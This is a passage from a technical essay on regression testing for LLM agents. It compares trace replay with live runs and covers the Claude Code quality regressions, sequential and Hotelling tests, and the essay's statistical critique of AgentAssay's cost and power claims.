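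*The Replay Gap* tests that assumption with about 900 live runs of coding agents. The experiment stopped a run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt its working environment and let either the same model or another one continue. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both small. For forks at the 30% mark, the results were:

| Who continued | First action differed from the record | Remaining steps before the first difference |
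|---|---|---|
| Small model, own run | 35% | 27% |
| Large model replaced small | 74% | 3% |
| Large model, own run | 6% | 74% |
| Small model replaced large | 77% | 8% |

When the model was changed early, more than 90% of the remaining recorded steps came after the new run had left the recorded path. But when it was changed at the 70% mark, 34% to 39% of the remaining steps came before the first difference. Even without a change of model, runs of the small model often diverged at temperature zero, probably because of how the server processed requests. Vispute and Kadam's proposal to test new prompts and models against recorded tool results has the same problem.

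The experiment also tested whether a separate, earlier run of the model that took over could predict each live result. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. They missed all three successes that followed a change of model and predicted two successes that didn't happen. These five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and more capable agents might give different results.

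A score can still be useful if it predicts live success despite these differences. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derived a bound that shows when it should:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1-M-\eta).$$

$J$ is the agent's live success rate, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps. $M$ is its average chance of choosing the recorded action, and $\eta$ is its average chance of choosing a different action that would also work. $C$ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situations than the recorded runs did, and equals 1 when there is no difference. The bound also requires that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the record.

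Suppose an agent matches 80% of the recorded actions, chooses another valid action 15% of the time and has at most ten steps. If $C=1$, the bound guarantees a live success rate of at least 50%. If the agent reaches some situations twice as often as the recorded runs did, the bound guarantees nothing. With 20 steps and a match rate of 60%, which is closer to the results for current phone agents, other valid actions would have to make up more than 35% of the agent's choices for the bound to guarantee anything.

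Match rates have shown moderate to strong correlations with live success. Yang and colleagues compared the two on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on Android phones, for successive versions of two models during training. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and 0.63 without the penalty. Match rates may therefore be more reliable for small changes than for large ones.

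Match rate is a less reliable guide to live success when comparing different kinds of agents. In Yang and colleagues' tables, the 3-billion-parameter GUI-Libra model and a GPT-4o agent have almost the same match rate (57.3% and 57.0%), but on AndroidWorld GUI-Libra succeeded on 25.2% of tasks and the GPT-4o agent on 42.6%. The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra model had a higher match rate than a GPT-5 agent (64.3% against 61.3%) but a lower live success rate (42.6% against 48.7%). Errors in the recorded data can also distort match rates. Yang and colleagues found that about 20% of the recorded actions in one popular dataset had the wrong type or position, and corrected them before testing.

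One way to improve the scores is to keep more of the new model's own behaviour in the history it sees. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the model's own output when its action matches the record and return to the recorded history when it doesn't. Across six models, the ordinary match rate explained 48% of the variation in live success on AndroidWorld, and the new score explained 62%. The rank correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.77. With only six models, even 0.77 could easily arise by chance, and the 62% comes from fitting a curve to six points. Qu and colleagues say that the score does not replace live evaluation.

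*UI-S1* (2025) reports that a similar score explained 93% of the variation on AndroidWorld, compared with 47% for an ordinary offline benchmark. The gap between 62% and 93% suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of models and details of the method.

*OpenCUA* (2025) describes an offline benchmark of 100 computer tasks that accepts several reasonable actions at each step, which avoids marking some valid choices as wrong. Its scores rose with live success according to a power law when agents had at most 15 steps. The relationship might be steep because errors compound. If a task takes 15 correct steps and the agent can't recover from mistakes, 95% accuracy per step gives a 46% success rate, and 93% gives 34%. In this example, an offline test would have to detect a two-point drop in step accuracy to catch a 12-point drop in live success.

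These scores are useful for choosing which of several candidates to run live first. But a correlation across models that differ widely in quality is weak evidence that the score can detect a drop of a few points between two versions of the same agent.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Live tests can miss regressions as well. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

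| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 7 April |
| 26 March | Faulty code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause | 10 April |
| 16 April | A prompt instruction to write less | 20 April |

The prompt change is the most similar to the shop's. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks before release and found no regression. After the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the instruction.

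Traces of the old prompt couldn't have revealed this drop, since none of them came from a model following the new instruction. The first tests of the new version didn't reveal it either, because they didn't include the kind of task that had become worse. The drop was also hard to detect because it was small. If the 3% means a drop of three percentage points from a 90% success rate, detecting it with 90% power would take about 1,933 runs per version.

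The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of failure. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company decided the shorter waits were worth the drop in quality. Many users disagreed. A regression test can measure a drop, but somebody still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

Complaints revealed the problems slowly. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and at first the company couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

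### When stored traces are enough

A gradual release creates the traces that a regression test needs. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and sends a random 5% of them to the candidate. After about seven hours, it has 143 traces of the candidate and about 2,700 of the baseline. The shop can then compare the two sets in code, without extra model calls. The baseline traces come from the same hours, so a change in the provider's model or in customers' requests would affect both versions.

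This still runs the candidate live, but with real customers instead of test cases. If its success rate is 80% instead of 90%, those 143 conversations include about 14 more failures than the old version would have had. For an agent that pays refunds, a team may want to run some tests before exposing anyone to the new version. Random assignment also matters because if the shop gives the candidate to its own employees first, their requests may be easier than customers', and the comparison could hide a regression.

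A team that has changed only deterministic code may also not need new model runs. It can replay recorded responses through the new code to check whether the code still sends the model exactly the same prompts and makes the same tool calls. If so, the model's behaviour on those recorded paths should not change.

Such a replay could catch the faulty code change in Claude Code. The code should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it did so again on every later turn. A test could replay a session with a long pause and check that the second prompt after the pause still contained the model's newer reasoning. This would require the trace store to contain such a session and the developers to think of checking the prompt. Anthropic says that the bug got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and that finding the cause took more than a week.

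## How should a release pipeline divide the work between stored traces and live runs?

Tests that need no model calls can run after every change to an agent. Live runs are worth paying for when a change could alter what the model does. For the online shop, whose trace store holds 2,000 runs of the current version, a pipeline might have five stages:

1. On every commit (a saved change to the code, prompt or tests), the pipeline checks the stored traces against the shop's rules and replays recorded incidents.
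2. If the commit changes code, the pipeline also replays a broad sample of ordinary traces through the new code.
3. If the commit changes the prompt, model or tools, the candidate handles 143 recorded requests live. That is enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% with 90% power, and costs about $3.
4. Before a release, the candidate handles 517 recorded requests live, which is enough to detect a drop to 85% and costs about $11.
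5. The new version then goes to a small share of customers. The pipeline stores its traces, checks them against the rules and keeps them as the next baseline.

If each run cost $5 to $15, stage 3 would cost $715 to $2,145 and stage 4 $2,585 to $7,755. A team with such an agent might test a day's changes together, but if the result was worse, the team would have to find out which change was responsible.

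The rule checks on every commit use stored traces, so their results can change only when someone changes a rule or a checker, or when new traces arrive. If a developer rewrites the prompt and every check passes, that shows only that the runs recorded with the old prompt obeyed the rules.

Replaying recorded incidents tests new code. Chawla and Koul recommend saving each incident in the agent's code repository with an assertion about what the agent should have done. Replaying all six of their small incidents took 3.5 milliseconds. A developer has to make a new recording whenever new code calls a stubbed step a different number of times than the recorded code did. Few teams seem to work this way yet. Huo and colleagues observe that traces are usually stored in monitoring products outside the test suite, and that developers who inspect them while debugging rarely turn those checks into automated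 tests.

Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | Tests without new agent runs | Live runs of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or checker | Check all stored traces again, including some with planted faults | None |
| Code between the calls | Full replay, comparing prompts and tool calls with the recorded ones | None if they match |
| A tool's internal code | Cut-point replay and unit tests | Small comparison if the model will see different results |
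| A tool's description, or the list of tools | Replay of any code that changed too | Small comparison, then the larger one |
| The prompt or the model | None that can detect a regression | Small comparison, then the larger one |
| Nothing, but the provider may have updated the model | Compare the names of the responding models | A small fixed set on a schedule |

Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, part of a course on using its models, recommends running tests on a schedule and after any change to a coding agent's standing instructions, skills or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). The scheduled runs are meant to catch unannounced model updates. If a changed skill lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before the team adopts it. After each production incident, the team responsible adds a permanent test for it to the suite.

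### Companies reuse requests, not results

In companies' published accounts, the recordings mostly supply realistic inputs, and the new version still runs live. Fin's *why not just ship it* describes how the makers of a customer-service agent run "backtests", which put a few thousand past conversations through both the production version and the candidate. They call this offline because no customer sees the replies, but both versions have to generate new replies.

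Running the production version again costs more than reusing its old replies, but it avoids an outdated baseline. With 3,000 independent conversations for each version, a team could detect a drop of about 2.4 percentage points from a 90% success rate. Long conversations are harder to test this way because a customer's later recorded messages respond to what the old version wrote.

Fin blocked one release after a judge found a problem. The team then spent about two months on prompt changes, backtests and reviews before it had a version with a higher resolution rate and fewer hallucinations than the one it started with.

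Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, builds its tests from real users' projects. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the company gets results on quality, cost, speed, errors and token use less than six hours after a model change. That would be too slow for every commit but is fast enough for choosing a model.

The live comparison should include requests unrelated to the change, as Datadog's experience shows. A new feature fed its investigation agent, Bits, a large amount of irrelevant data, which made the agent worse in unrelated scenarios. The company noticed only when employees began to see many failed investigations. It had tried replaying cases live and testing tools individually, but neither was enough. Testing tools individually can miss such problems because a tool can work perfectly and still return information that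 confuses the model.

The set of test requests also changes. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed successive releases of a multi-agent application and found that its success rate fell as the developers added harder questions. Whenever a team adds questions, it needs to run the baseline on them too.

### Deploy, block or ask a person

After the tests, Bhardwaj's deployment gate makes one of three decisions:

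| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Every scenario passes, and overall coverage reaches a chosen minimum |
| Block | At least one scenario fails |
| Ask a person | No scenario fails, but at least one is inconclusive or coverage is too low |

An inconclusive result means that the runs so far fit both an acceptable agent and an unacceptable one. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of at least 85%. In his test of a fixed requirement, a scenario passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 85%, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If 90% of the runs succeed, the verdict depends on how many there were:

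| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

If the pipeline counted inconclusive results as passes, a team could get a bad version through by running fewer tests. If it counted them as failures, it would block good versions whenever the budget was small.

An unchanged agent can easily appear to get worse on particular tasks. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* compares two sets of runs by the same coding agent on the same 500 tasks. The agent solved 70.6% of them the first time and 72.8% the second, but the results of 53 tasks changed, 21 of them from pass to fail. A release gate that blocked a version for failing any task its predecessor had solved would have blocked this unchanged agent because of those 21 tasks.

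The person who receives an inconclusive result can order more runs, read the failed traces, or release the version to a few customers. The best choice depends on the possible harm. A shop might accept some doubt about a new greeting, but not about a new refund procedure. Some failures justify blocking a release without a statistical test. If the candidate pays a refund without first looking up the order, even once in the live runs, the gate can block it, provided the baseline doesn't do the same.

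Bhardwaj's algorithm for the gate would send many good versions to a person. It uses a sequential test to stop live runs early, but then applies the regression test from the previous section to the results, and that test returns "pass" only if there were enough runs to reach the chosen power. A candidate that succeeded in all 22 of its runs would therefore get an inconclusive result. Using the sequential test's verdict instead would avoid this.

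He also recommends running each scenario at most 30 times in routine checks, which he considers enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. But with 30 runs of each version, a test at the 5% level would detect a drop from 90% to 75% less than half the time.

A team can also undo the three-way decision by accident. The AgentAssay software exits with code 0 for deploy, 1 for block and 2 for ask a person. Pipelines normally treat every code except 0 as a failure, but a team can configure 2 as a warning. If nobody has to respond to the warning, versions with inconclusive test results go live.

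### Stopping a live test early

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he set out in a 1947 book, evaluates the evidence after every run. Bhardwaj uses it to compare two possibilities: the agent's success rate is $\theta$, or it has dropped to $\theta-\delta$. With $r_i=1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the running total after $k$ runs is

$$\Lambda_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[r_i\ln\frac{\theta-\delta}{\theta}+(1-r_i)\ln\frac{1-\theta+\delta}{1-\theta}\right].$$

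The agent passes if the total falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and fails if it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. For success rates of 90% and 80% and the same error rates as before, the limits are −2.25 and 2.89. Each success lowers the total by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels about six successes.

Suppose candidate A fails on runs 6 and 15, and candidate B fails on runs 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 16:

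| After run | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.59 | 1.03 |
| 10 | −0.37 | 1.25 |
| 16 | −0.26 | 2.98, fail |
| 33 | −2.26, pass | |

An agent that never fails passes the sequential test after 20 runs. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 102 for a test with a fixed number of runs. Bhardwaj reports an average of 34 for an agent with an 80% success rate, but his formula gives 54.

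The test saves fewer runs when the success rate is between the two. At 85%, it takes about 78 runs on average, and either verdict is nearly equally likely. A pipeline therefore needs a limit on the number of runs, and should return "inconclusive" when it reaches that limit.

The sequential test also compares the candidate with a fixed rate $\theta$, not with the baseline's traces. A candidate that succeeds 90% of the time will usually pass, even if the old version succeeded 95% of the time. The stored traces can help the team choose a realistic $\theta$.

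### Comparing behaviour instead of success

A pass or fail verdict discards most of what is in a trace. Bhardwaj's behavioural fingerprint keeps more of it by turning each trace into a list of numbers. For the original refund trace, it would contain:

| Feature | Values for the refund trace |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 25% of steps each for `lookup_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund`, none for `escalate` |
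| Structure | Four steps, plus how deeply tool calls are nested and how often the reasoning branches |
| Output | Length and complexity of the final reply |
| Types of action | 75% tool calls, 25% replies |
| Errors | No errors, so no recoveries |
| Cost | $0.022 in total, $0.0055 per step |

Hotelling's test extends the familiar t-test, which compares two averages, to many measurements at once. It determines whether the average fingerprints of two versions, $\bar{f}_b$ and $\bar{f}_c$, differ by more than the variation between runs would explain:

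$$T^2=\frac{n_bn_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar{f}_b-\bar{f}_c)^{\top}S^{-1}(\bar{f}_b-\bar{f}_c).$$

Here $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of traces, and the matrix $S$ describes how much each measurement varies and which measurements vary together. Before the test, Bhardwaj reduces the fingerprint to the few combinations of measurements that account for 95% of the variation.

Suppose the only measurement is reply length. It averages 40 words in 20 baseline traces and 30 words in 20 candidate traces, with a standard deviation of 10 words in both. Then $T^2 = 10 \times (10/10)^2 = 10$, well above the limit of 4.1 for a 5% false-alarm rate. But if the shop had just told the agent to write shorter replies, the changed fingerprint would show that the agent was following its instructions, which may be an improvement.

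The agent can also become worse without changing its fingerprint. If it refunded $95 instead of $59, every number in the table could stay the same. Bhardwaj argues that the fingerprint test needs no more runs than a comparison of success rates, even when the change is mainly in the success rate. His proof requires the fingerprint to include the success rate, but his definition of the fingerprint doesn't include it.

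Fingerprints are more useful when a team expects no change, for example after tidying up code or when checking whether a provider has updated a model. Any clear difference is then a reason to read some traces and run a proper quality test.

### Budgets from measured variance, and cheaper models

Bhardwaj also uses fingerprints to decide how many runs a test needs. The pipeline makes about ten calibration runs, measures how much their fingerprints vary, and assigns fewer test runs to agents that behave more consistently. In his example of a stable agent, the formula gives five runs. The algorithm raises this to the minimum of 15, then adds a safety margin of about 45%, which gives 22. Every agent for which the formula gives 15 or fewer gets the same 22 runs, so the measured variance makes no difference for the most stable agents.

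The formula seems to be wrong as well. It expresses the smallest change worth detecting relative to the variance and then multiplies by the variance, so it counts the variance twice. For the same size of change, this formula gives five runs, his formula for Hotelling's test gives 209, and a standard power calculation gives about 135 runs of each version.

Consistent behaviour also doesn't imply a consistent success rate. An agent could follow the same four steps every time and still enter the wrong amount in one run out of ten. A better run budget would be based on the baseline's success rate, which the trace store already contains. To detect a ten-point drop with 90% power, a team needs about 107 runs of each version if the baseline succeeds 98% of the time, but about 386 if it succeeds 70%. Ten calibration runs are too few to estimate that rate, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the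 time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Another way to save money is to run most tests on a cheaper model, called a proxy. The simplest use of a proxy is to screen new prompts. If a prompt fails on the proxy, a developer can look for the cause before paying for runs on the expensive model. The failure is only a warning, though, because the expensive model may handle the same prompt well.

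Proxy runs can also make an estimate for the expensive model more precise. Suppose both models attempt the same few requests, and the proxy does worse on them than on a larger set. Those requests were probably harder than average, so the team can adjust the expensive model's score upwards. In Bhardwaj's appendix, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n_e}+\frac{\rho^2}{n_c}\right]$$

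if both models' results vary equally. Here $n_e$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of expensive and cheap runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' results. However many proxy runs the team adds, the part that depends on $n_e$ remains. Bhardwaj measures $\rho$ on fingerprints, so it may not apply to success rates. A prompt change could also affect one model more than the other, in which case the old correlation would no longer hold. And if the change is a switch to a new expensive model, the team has no correlation for that model until it runs it.

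### AgentAssay's cost experiment

Bhardwaj tested most of these methods in an experiment with four models and three kinds of agent. He compared five approaches 25 times on each of ten combinations of model and task, which gave 1,250 data points:

| Approach | Average live runs | Average cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0 |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0 |
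| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
| The same with a variance-based budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 0.86 |
| "Full system" with stored traces | 0 | $0 | 0.94 |

In the experiment, Bhardwaj didn't make any of the agents worse, and every agent succeeded in 100% of its runs. The pass/fail tests have a power of 0 because there was no drop in success to find, so finding no regression was the correct result.

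The 0.86 means the fingerprint test reported a difference in 86% of cases, but Bhardwaj doesn't describe any change it should have found. If the traces in each comparison came from the same agent version, these were false alarms, at 17 times the intended rate of 5%. If they came from different versions, the test found differences in behaviour that had no effect on success. Either way, the number doesn't measure how well the test detects a worse agent.

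Sequential testing does save runs, but the 78% figure probably overstates the saving. The number of runs was always 22, as it would be if the agent never failed. With the settings in the worked example above, an unbroken series of successes ends after 20 runs, so the settings behind the 22-run result were probably slightly different. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs, and the saving would be closer to half than to 78%.

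The last row can't describe a test of a new version, because with no live runs the system can only have analysed existing traces. Bhardwaj himself points out in Theorem 7.3 that a new version may have none. His download page has a more realistic diagram, in which every new version goes through 5 to 10 calibration runs and then further live tests.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For sequential testing combined with fingerprints, the table gives a power of 0.86, but the text and a figure caption also give 0.79. Adding the variance-based budget supposedly raises power from 0.79 to 0.80, but the table shows no change. The full system has a power of 0.94 in the table and 0.98 in the text. Bhardwaj lists 6,500 trials and a total cost of $59.64 on the Zenodo archive, while the report gives 7,605 trials and $227.

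The 1,250 data points also cannot all come from separate runs. The approach with a fixed number of runs would alone have needed 25,000 runs (25 repetitions of 100 runs for each of ten combinations), more than three times as many as the whole study had. The analysis must have reused runs many times, so the repetitions were not independent.

A better experiment would plant known faults to measure missed regressions and test unchanged versions to measure false alarms. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) does the first part for a system that handles support tickets, using samples of 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt lowered the share of tickets that passed the policy checks by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other, and the gate blocked the changed version in both cases.

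A few runs would reveal a drop that large. A subtler variant that changed how the system routed tickets also failed the gate, although in one dataset its policy score fell by only two points and its routing score by one. Two points is about one ticket in 60, so an unchanged version might fail the same gate by chance. Thresholds are a common weakness of such gates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which also proposes tests for model updates, acknowledges that its thresholds were chosen by intuition, without statistical calibration.

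### How $750 became $11.10

Bhardwaj illustrates the combined savings with a customer-support agent that has 50 test scenarios. A run costs $0.15 on the target model and $0.01 on a proxy. He reduces the cost of a regression check in four steps:

| Step | Runs on the target model | Runs on the proxy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios | 5,000 | 0 | $750.00 |
| Test 35 scenarios only on stored traces | 1,500 | 0 | $225.00 |
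| Use 22 runs per scenario | 330 | 0 | $49.50 |
| Move 17 of the 22 to the proxy | 75 | 255 | $13.80 |
| Start from the results of earlier tests | 60 | 210 | $11.10 |

He concludes that the check costs about 68 times less and still has a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. But about 71% of the saving comes from no longer testing 35 of the 50 scenarios for regression. The stored traces for those 35 can show whether the old version broke a rule, but the check won't detect a regression there even if the new version fails every request.

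The other 15 scenarios get four runs each on the target model. If the team treats any failure in a scenario's four runs as a regression, it will raise a false alarm 34% of the time when the agent still succeeds on 90% of runs, and miss a drop to 80% success 41% of the time. Allowing one failure would reduce false alarms but miss more regressions.

The 14 proxy runs per scenario don't make up the difference. Bhardwaj assumes a correlation of 0.82 between the two models. The 18 runs are then worth about 13 runs on the target model by the formula in his main text, but only about eight by the variance formula in his appendix. Under the appendix formula, even unlimited proxy runs would bring the total to only about 12, fewer than the 22 he started with.

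Starting from earlier results adds the risk described in the previous section. According to his appendix, the false-alarm rate could rise from 5% to 37% in the worst case.

If the team only wants to know whether the agent has become worse overall, it could run the candidate on 143 requests drawn at random from all 50 scenarios and compare the results with 2,000 stored runs of the baseline on the same mix. At $0.15 a run, this would cost about $21 and would detect a drop in the success rate from 90% to 80% with the stated error rates. It wouldn't reliably detect a failure limited to one scenario, because that would lower the overall rate by less than two points. But each scenario would get about three runs, and if all three failed, the team could run that scenario another 20 times for $3.
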